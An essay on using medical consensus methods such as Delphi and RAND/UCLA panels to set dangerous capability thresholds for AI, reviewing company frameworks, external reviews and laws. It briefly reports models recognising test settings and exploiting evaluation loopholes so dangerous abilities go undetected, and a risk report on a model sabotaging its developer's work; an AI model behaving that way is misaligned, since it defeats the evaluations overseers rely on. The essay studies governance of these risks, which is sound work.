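# Medical consensus panels as a model for setting dangerous capability thresholds in AI

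## Dangerous capability thresholds and medical consensus methods

Dangerous capability thresholds are predefined levels of ability in an AI model at which its developer has to add safeguards, hold back a release or take some other action. They cover abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. Medical consensus methods are formal procedures that groups of experts use to judge how to treat patients when research gives no clear answer. Health researchers have used them for decades and have studied how well they work.

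Dangerous capability thresholds and medical consensus methods both exist because people have to make decisions before they have good evidence. A cardiologist has to treat a patient this week, though nobody may ever run the trial that would settle the best treatment. An AI company with a finished model has to choose what to do with it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Several companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when their pre-release tests neither showed that new models were dangerous nor ruled out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. People at the companies had to decide what to do despite this uncertainty, and the companies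 released the models with additional safeguards.

For the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined them into an estimate for the whole accident. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that this method works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, and that it suits general-purpose AI poorly without major changes because such AI operates in open-ended settings. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "state of the art" risk modelling, but its drafters did not define the phrase, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. Some researchers are adapting the engineering methods to AI, but they still rely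 on expert judgement for many of the numbers.

### Thresholds, evaluations and uplift

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or help a person do it. For example, testers might give a model a practice copy of a company's network and see whether it can break in. If the model fails, that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

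Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Suppose 10 of 100 students complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 25 of 100 similar students complete it with those tools plus a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. The comparison group matters because a model can score highly on an evaluation by reproducing alarming material found in any university library, without making anyone more able to cause harm.

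A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. For example, a company might commit to withholding a model that can guide someone with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus until the safeguards are good enough. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. An illustrative one would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model leads to a thousand deaths. A red line marks a capability or behaviour that people treat as unacceptable whatever safeguards are in place. One might bar the use of any model that copies itself onto outside computers without permission, even under close monitoring. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, whose drafters chose to ban the weapons rather than manage the risk.

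People ultimately care about risk, and capability is the part of it that they can test. If, to use invented numbers, 100 people a year would seriously attempt some attack, and a model raised each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the model would add 100 × 2/10,000 = 0.02 expected successes a year, or one every fifty years. An uplift study helps estimate the difference between the two success rates, though usually by testing a harmless stand-in for the real task. It gives no information about how many people would try or how many would die if one succeeded. Experts have to estimate those quantities, and somebody then has to decide how much added harm is too much.

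Developers do not always explicitly link their capability thresholds to risk thresholds. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is close to a risk threshold but does not specify a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only half marks on this item, partly because the company had not explicitly linked its capability thresholds to that definition.

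People also use the terms differently. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and OECD.AI, Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 and gave them a table of definitions before the questions. The table defines a capability threshold as a combination of model capabilities and "adequate mitigations". They note beneath it that this definition is not universal, since some practitioners mean a capability paired with its safeguards, while others could use the term to mean the capability alone, with safeguards as the response to crossing it. They also note that "red lines" has no universally accepted definition.

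The two readings can lead to different ratings of the same model. Suppose two experts agree that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and its developer has strong filters in place. On the narrower reading, the model has crossed the threshold, and the filters are the safeguards the company must therefore provide. On the broader reading, an expert could say that the model has not crossed the threshold because the filters are adequate. The narrower reading is the better starting point for collecting and comparing expert ratings because it separates a factual question about the model from a judgement about protection.

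### Why doctors turned to formal panels

Medicine uses expert panels partly because clinical trials cover so few of the decisions doctors face. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues, 1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, observed that few areas of health care have enough rigorous research to support guidelines, and that many may never have it. Where trials do exist, their results can be too general to guide the care of a particular patient. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) give the example of a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two coronary arteries that spares the upper part of the left anterior descending artery, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test and low to moderate surgical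 risk. A trial may show that surgery helps heart patients on average but include too few patients like this one to show whether it helps them. AI developers face a similar gap when they have test results for one model with one set of tools and must decide about a newer model with different ones.

There was also evidence that doctors' unaided judgement left some patients without procedures they needed and gave others procedures they did not need. Robert Brook was the physician who identified the need for what became the RAND/UCLA method. He and his colleagues were surprised to find that the share of inappropriate procedures in a region was not related to the number performed there. Brook later told a US Senate committee about a study that found both gross underuse and gross overuse in the United Kingdom, where doctors performed a seventh as many cardiac procedures as in the United States.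 Researchers could not detect this by counting operations, so they needed criteria for judging each case.

Murphy and colleagues argue against simply asking the best available doctor, because choosing that doctor is itself a problem, one person may not have all the relevant information, and a single verdict may persuade few colleagues. Ordinary committees also have faults. Psychologists have found that people sometimes conform to a group's judgement even about the length of a line. In meetings, a senior or talkative member can dominate, and the wish to agree can end a discussion before anyone has examined the alternatives. The designers of formal methods tried to keep the advantages of a group while controlling these effects.

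#### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, devised the Delphi method for the Air Force in the late 1940s and early 1950s to better forecast new technology and its effects on warfare. They named it after the Greek oracle. In *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) identify its defining features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Panellists fill in a questionnaire separately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's responses and then answer again. Two or three rounds are usually enough. Since nobody knows who gave which answer, panellists can change position without embarrassment, and famous panellists have no extra influence. The drawback is that people who never talk to one another find it harder to learn why they disagree.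 RAND's researchers published the first journal article on the method in 1963, and from the 1980s medicine became its largest user.

#### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique brings people into one room but restricts how they interact. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes four stages in which members silently generate ideas, share them in a round robin, discuss them for clarification, and vote on or rank them. André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven, who developed the technique, thought that people in ordinary meetings keep half-formed ideas to themselves and that groups settle too early on a single suggestion, so they had members write down their ideas before discussing them.

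#### The consensus conference

A consensus conference resembles a jury trial. A panel of about ten people hears from outside experts and interest groups in an open meeting, questions them, and then withdraws to agree on a written statement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held its first such conference, on breast cancer screening, from 14 to 16 September 1977, according to the National Academies' *NIH Consensus Development Conferences*. The programme produced more than 160 statements before NIH retired it in 2013. By then, many other organisations were reviewing medical evidence, according to the NIH Office of Disease Prevention's *Consensus Development Program*. Panels could include minority views in a statement, but the method has no numerical ratings, so a reader cannot measure how divided the members were.

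#### The RAND/UCLA method

In the mid-1980s, researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) combined Delphi's private ratings and feedback with the structured face-to-face discussion of a nominal group. Their panellists read a review of the evidence, then rate from 1 to 9 how appropriate a procedure is in each of many precisely described scenarios. They discuss the results and rate the scenarios again in private. A procedure is appropriate if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, regardless of cost.

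Specialists disagree on what to call this hybrid. Its developers called it a modified Delphi, but Murphy and colleagues class it as a modified nominal group. Fitch and colleagues keep the Delphi label but say it is not really a consensus method, because its purpose is to detect whether experts agree and its moderators do not try to force agreement. This is attractive for AI because if half a panel thinks that some level of biological skill calls for a halt and the other half thinks it harmless, a regulator is better off knowing about the split than receiving a compromise that hides it.

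### What panels might do for AI thresholds

Fink, Kosecoff and colleagues (1984) reported in *Consensus methods* that advocates of formal consensus believed experts in a structured setting, with the best available information, can reach solutions that are "more justifiable and credible than otherwise". For AI, the question is whether such procedures can make capability thresholds more consistent, more open and better justified. Consistency means that separate groups of experts, given the same evidence, set the threshold at about the same level. Openness means that outsiders can see who made the judgement, what evidence they had and how far they disagreed. A well-justified threshold also needs reasons that connect the chosen level of ability to actual harm.

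Fitch and colleagues say their method extrapolates from an evidence base to a larger set of cases, and they expect less reliable ratings when that base is weak. For many AI risks, the evidence is weaker than any that heart surgeons work with. Formal consensus exercises can also lack openness. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) wrote a reporting checklist, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, because medical researchers so often describe these exercises badly. Some leave out how they chose participants, and some never define consensus.

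Justification is the hardest of the three. Murphy and colleagues stress that consensus development is a way to make policy decisions and creates no new scientific knowledge, so a panel that pools its members' knowledge may also capture their "collective ignorance". Experts on AI risk could follow a careful procedure, publish every rating, agree closely and still put the threshold in the wrong place. Medical researchers have been able to look for this kind of failure in their own panels by convening several on the same question, varying their members and comparing the ratings with patients' later outcomes.

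## How companies and governments set thresholds now

AI developers write most of the capability thresholds in use today, and their own executives decide whether a model has crossed them. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and puts capability thresholds first among the elements these policies share.

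Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have three of the most detailed policies. As of 2 December 2026, the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

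### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it. The higher one covers models that can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the weapon could cause an event as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

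OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw unknown to the software's maker.

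Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons covers models that give "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so add to expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 Google added a second tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe. The two CBRN definitions differ in little except the words "significant" and "severe", so two experts could agree about what a model can do and still put it in different tiers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post on a newsletter by staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), criticises Google for not explaining how the tiers differ in practice.

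The companies also measure help against different baselines.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What the help is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | No comparison stated |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-resourced teams | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
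| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |

The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose that 5 of 100 novices complete a task without generative AI, 10 complete it with the best models of 2023, and 20 complete it with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate compared with the first baseline and doubles it compared with the second. Two companies could run the same study with different baselines and reach different conclusions about whether the help was significant.

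The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has written of an "emerging industry consensus" on biosafety. The companies agree on the general concern, that a model could help people without specialist training make a weapon, but not on a baseline or on how much help is too much. The forum's members are AI developers, so this is a consensus among the companies that would have to act if a model crossed the threshold.

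### Who decides, and on what evidence

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The chief executive and the officer also make the final decision on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. Their main evidence is a Risk Report, which the company's own specialists draft every three to six months. After approving a report, they send it to the board and the trust. Those bodies must also approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other developers' models are already dangerous.

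Anthropic used to specify some of its tests in advance. It stopped in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It then required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so its current policy goes further and calls for "strong" arguments for safety. This lets assessors use all the evidence, including tests that nobody had thought of when the policy was written, but it also makes the result depend more on who is assessing. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is, and would eventually like third parties to judge the arguments.

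Anthropic records some dissent. Staff comments on a Risk Report go to the chief executive, the board and the trust. Outside reviewers must say where and why they disagree with the report's main claims, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk, though the trust can request one at other times. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish how many of its own experts objected.

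OpenAI gives the first judgement to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from different parts of the company. The group reviews automated tests and slower "deep dives", which can include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from a model. It then advises OpenAI's leaders, who make a decision that the board can reverse. OpenAI does not commit to publishing how the group's members were split.

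Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It gives the model extra tools and computing power because an attacker might do the same. It also sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level to warn staff if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, staff and sometimes outside experts assess how close it is to the level. If they conclude that the model is still far from the level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was too cautious, but it lets the same people respond to an alert and change the threshold.

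Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an "appropriate governance function" inside Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google does not specify who performs this function, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

None of the three frameworks provides for experts to rate a model separately on a fixed scale, as a medical panel rates a procedure, or defines how much disagreement would make a verdict unreliable. These omissions distinguish the frameworks from the consensus methods in the previous section more than their reliance on judgement does, because doctors also rely on judgement.

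### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

Companies have had to decide what to do when the evidence does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, although it had been able to do so for every earlier model. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

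In a small trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access but no AI scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The improvement was large, but a written plan is still some distance from a working weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, so it treated the remaining doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards. It added classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and tightened its protection against theft of the model.

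The episode also shows how much control a company has over its own rules. On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a way to bypass the safeguards than through theft. That may well be correct, but the company was judging whether the change was justified just before it had to meet the standard. Medical researchers have studied this kind of conflict of interest in their own panels.

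OpenAI used similar reasoning about cybersecurity in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August about Astra, a model it had not yet released. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from internal tests over the previous few days, along with expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Any panel that replaced or advised such a decision would have to reach its judgment within days or do most of its work beforehand.

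A "cannot rule out" rule is cautious only if the judgement behind it is sound. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

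The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. A company's response to a model crossing a threshold can therefore depend on what competitors are doing. Google likewise considers whether other public models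 have similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

This is a defensible way to decide what to do but a poor way to judge what a model can do, and the two questions are easier to keep separate if different people answer them.

### A disputed threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best documented case of outsiders checking a company's assessment. The threshold addresses the worry that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that other dangers would arrive before anyone had prepared for them. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

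Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have otherwise. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the annual "effective scaleup" is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. A doubled rate would fit two such years into one, for a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scaleup. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

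The February 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold could be read as meaning either a doubling of progress or a doubling of researchers' productivity, so the company clarified it in April. In July it considered a case in which AI tools made progress much faster than it would have been without them, but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize".

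METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this threshold more than once, with access to non-public material. In its review of the February 2026 report (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*), METR thought that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its review of the August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

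According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote in August that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depended on how each side handled the uncertainty. Zinner also reports METR's remark that most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The remark does not specify how many leaned the other way, or how strongly.

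On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling it expects. This makes sense because benchmark results trail the research that produced them, and a company that waited for clear results would act late. But Zinner points out that METR could not discuss some of Anthropic's forecasts because the company had redacted them. Outsiders therefore don't have enough evidence to check Anthropic's conclusion.

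Google has a similar threshold, for AI use that leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but gives no figure for "substantially". In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Anthropic and Google may be describing real differences between their laboratories or applying different standards, but their published definitions are too different for a reader to tell.

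Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue for a stricter standard, under which evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Medical researchers test this kind of reliability by giving the same cases to different panels. METR's reviews come closest to such a test for the AI companies, but METR read and judged Anthropic's case rather than assessing the model from scratch with the same staffing and data as Anthropic. Its view was therefore not independent in the way a second panel's would be. Still, the reviews show that two well-informed groups could differ on a threshold that Anthropic had already revised twice to make clearer.

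### The missing risk tolerance

Even if evaluators agreed on every model, they would still need to know how much risk the thresholds are meant to allow. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries where failures can kill people. Its 65 criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

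Nearly all the companies scored poorly on stating a quantitative risk tolerance, which is in effect a risk threshold. Most also failed to name a capability level at which they would pause development. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company with a vague document may still behave carefully. Companies including Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks but still lack numerical risk tolerances. Google aims to reduce risk to "an acceptable level", and Anthropic aims to keep attackers from becoming "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe.

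A threshold is easier to check when the company has stated how much risk it will accept. Suppose two experts agree that a model adds one expected attack every fifty years. If the company has said it will accept one every thousand years, both can see that the model is far over the limit. Without that figure, they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the model is acceptable, and no further testing will settle it. Nobody can estimate such rare events well, but a stated tolerance would at least show which disagreements are about the evidence and which are about how much danger people should accept.

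### Laws and official plans

Governments have mostly required companies to have thresholds without setting the thresholds themselves. GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws leave companies much of the discretion they had under the voluntary frameworks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, has the most specific rules on thresholds. Signatories must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each serious risk they identify. The tiers must be based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. Companies must explain how they chose the tiers, estimate when they expect to exceed the highest one their models have reached, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. The timing estimates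 may draw on surveys and combined forecasts, which leaves room for formal methods of collecting expert opinion. The code does not require these methods, and each company still chooses its own tiers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define thresholds and assess whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI bases its thresholds on severe harm, which it defines as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a danger could be catastrophic under the law without reaching that level. The law refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk but gives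 no probability. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers. Those definitions determine who has to publish a framework, but companies still choose their own capability thresholds.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This deadline implements an accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

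## How a RAND/UCLA panel rates appropriateness

The organisers of a RAND/UCLA panel decide in advance which cases the experts will rate, what scale they will use and how much disagreement will prevent a verdict. At the large AI companies, by contrast, experts advise on a dangerous capability and executives decide how much weight to give the advice. *A Method for the Detailed Assessment of the Appropriateness of Medical Technologies* (Brook, Chassin and colleagues, 1991) describes applying the RAND/UCLA method to six procedures, including bypass surgery, gallbladder removal and colonoscopy. It argues that judging appropriateness takes expert opinion as well as trials, partly because researchers often run trials under ideal conditions, so the results may not hold in ordinary hospitals.

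Fitch and colleagues illustrate most steps with coronary revascularisation, which restores the blood supply to the heart. Surgeons can do this with a bypass, which carries blood around a narrowed artery, and cardiologists can do it with angioplasty, which opens the artery from the inside. Their example is again a patient with severe chest pain and disease in two arteries. The panel has to judge whether each procedure would do such a patient more good than harm.

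### Preparing the evidence and the cases

The organisers first review the research, so that all the panellists work from the same evidence. They use the best evidence they can find, even if it comes from studies without a control group, whereas a Cochrane review, a type of medical review, generally covers only well-run randomised trials. They label each study by type so that panellists can judge its strength. Fitch and colleagues rank nine types, from large randomised trials down to reports on a series of patients. A review done from scratch takes at least six months of work.

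Meanwhile, doctors who know the procedure and researchers who know the method write the list of scenarios. They choose the facts that doctors use to make the decision and combine them in a grid. For a Spanish panel on coronary revascularisation in 1996, the facts included:

- six patterns of artery disease
- two grades of chest pain
- three bands of ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat
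- three kinds of stress-test result
- two levels of drug treatment
- two levels of surgical risk

Combining these gives 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 possible patients. The Spanish organisers also divided patients into chapters by their main problem, such as stable chest pain or a recent heart attack, and the whole list had about 2,000 scenarios.

A good list of scenarios covers most of the patients doctors see, places no patient in two scenarios, and groups patients who are similar enough that one rating suits them all. It also has to be short enough to finish, but finer distinctions make it longer. Past lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery. Fitch and colleagues consider anything over 2,000 difficult to manage.

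A grid often includes combinations of features that real patients rarely or never have. Many organisers accept this because they cannot easily tell beforehand which combinations occur, and because panellists may find a consistently structured list easier to rate. In *An Adaptation of the RAND/UCLA Modified Delphi Panel Method*, Broder, Gibbs and Yermilov (2022) argue that a grid also makes panellists consider whether each feature matters, because neighbouring scenarios usually differ in only one or two. A doctor with a complicated older patient, by contrast, might consider only the patient's age. This explanation is plausible, but Broder and colleagues support it with general research on decision-making, not with a comparison of different rating forms.

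The organisers also define every term in the list. Doctors in different countries may mean different things by a "positive stress test" or "high surgical risk", so two panellists may give different ratings because they are imagining different patients. AI experts have the same problem when they read "capability threshold" differently. The definitions can be very specific. For a European panel on endoscopy, an episode of indigestion had to last at least seven days, and a new one could begin only after a month without symptoms or treatment.

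Some organisers hold an extra meeting, called "round zero", before any rating. In a Dutch study of treatments for an enlarged prostate, the panellists used this meeting to discuss the patients, treatments and cut-off points they would consider. The researchers found very little disagreement in the first-round ratings.

### Choosing the panel

A panel has 7 to 15 members. RAND's first panels had nine, enough for several specialities but few enough for everyone to join the discussion. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes a RAND panel as five academics and four practising clinicians. Broder and colleagues use 10 to 13 members.

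Organisers ask medical societies for nominations, partly because a society that has taken part is more likely to support the result. They choose among the nominees based on standing in the field, freedom from conflicts of interest, location and type of practice. A US panel on coronary revascularisation had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform invasive procedures, one cardiologist who does not, and two general internists. A Spanish panel had four members from each of these three heart specialities and no internists, because internists in Spain do not take part in decisions about revascularisation. The mix matters because doctors who perform a procedure tend to rate it more highly than others do.

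Fitch and colleagues advise organisers to avoid domineering people and those with rigid views on the subject. This improves the meeting but gives organisers a lot of discretion. If they mistake a well-founded minority opinion for rigidity, they will remove some of the disagreement the panel exists to detect.

### The first round and the nine-point scale

Panellists have four to six weeks to complete the first round alone, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. Reading the review takes five to ten hours. A practised panellist can rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, so a list of 2,000 takes another 10 to 13 hours.

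For the heart patient, each panellist circles one number for bypass surgery and another for angioplasty. A 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and a 9 means the opposite. Panellists give their own best judgement rather than guessing what other experts would say. They also imagine an average patient who sees an average doctor in an average hospital. Otherwise, a cardiologist might rate bypass surgery low only because the local surgeons do it badly. Panellists ignore cost, because Fitch and colleagues think patients and payers should join that discussion once doctors have decided whether a procedure works.

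A 5 can mean either that the benefits and harms are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. If several large trials found that surgery helped and harmed patients like this one about equally, a panellist could confidently choose 5. If nobody had studied such patients, another panellist could choose 5 for lack of evidence. More trials would probably be a waste in the first case but very useful in the second.

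The cardiologist Lloyd Klein made a similar objection to criteria that US heart specialists developed with this method. He told the medical news site Healio (2014) that conflicting data are "completely different" from no data, but that the scores from 4 to 6 do not distinguish between them. One solution is for panellists to rate the quality of the evidence as well, as the members of a European coronary panel did for each of their decisions in 1998. Another is to let panellists decline to answer. *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, a study of how to make laboratory antibodies more reliable, let panellists choose "don't know" when an item was outside their expertise and excluded those answers from its calculations.

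The second question solves more of the problem. A "don't know" option helps panellists who lack expertise, but a panellist who knows the field well and finds no evidence in it may still choose 5. Leaving answers out also means that the number of ratings can vary between items, so readers need to know how many experts rated each one.

### The meeting and the second round

At the meeting, each panellist receives a sheet that shows, without names, how many people chose each rating and marks the panellist's own choice. The moderator has another document with everyone's individual ratings and can see, for example, that the surgeons gave low ratings and the cardiologists gave high ones.

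The moderator is usually a doctor, but preferably not a specialist in the procedure. The meeting lasts one or two days, and the group spends most of it on scenarios with widely scattered ratings. The moderator tries to find out whether panellists, such as surgeons and cardiologists rating angioplasty, really disagree about the same patient or have misunderstood something. For example, if a scenario for "mild" chest pain covers two classes of severity, some panellists may be thinking of the milder class and others of the more severe one. The group can then split the scenario and rate each class separately. It can also combine scenarios. One coronary panel merged two bands of ejection fraction after deciding that the difference didn't affect its ratings.

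The moderator explains at the start that panellists do not have to agree, and avoids asking anyone in front of the group why their rating differs from everyone else's. A neutral question, such as how they would approach this patient, lets them explain without defending themselves. When no evidence can settle an argument, the moderator moves on. After discussing each chapter, panellists privately rate every scenario in it again, including those on which they have not changed their minds. Coulter and colleagues think that consensus conferences, whose members have to agree on a joint statement, often produce the "lowest common denominator".

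On its website, RAND calls its method "a mechanism for reaching formal agreement". The agreement is formal in the sense that the organisers calculate it from the panellists' private ratings. The panellists do not negotiate it and need not reach a common position.

Coulter and colleagues report that the spread of ratings still falls in most second rounds. Broder and colleagues, who work for a consulting firm that runs such panels, report that the share of items with disagreement fell by half after one online meeting in March 2020. Panellists may have cleared up misunderstandings and learned from one another, or they may have moved towards the group because it is uncomfortable to be the exception. Private ratings reduce that pressure but cannot remove it, since everyone has seen the distribution and heard the discussion. A written record of the meeting helps readers judge why the ratings converged,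 because it shows which definitions and scenarios the group changed.

Broder and colleagues moved their meetings online during the COVID-19 pandemic. They divide the discussion into blocks of two to four hours on consecutive days, totalling six or seven hours. The online format makes it easier to include busy doctors and people who do not want to travel, but panellists lose the informal conversations over breaks and meals that used to build respect within the group.

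### From ratings to a verdict

The organisers classify each scenario by the median of the second-round ratings and by whether the panel disagreed.

| Median | No disagreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Inappropriate | Uncertain |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 7 to 9 | Appropriate | Uncertain |

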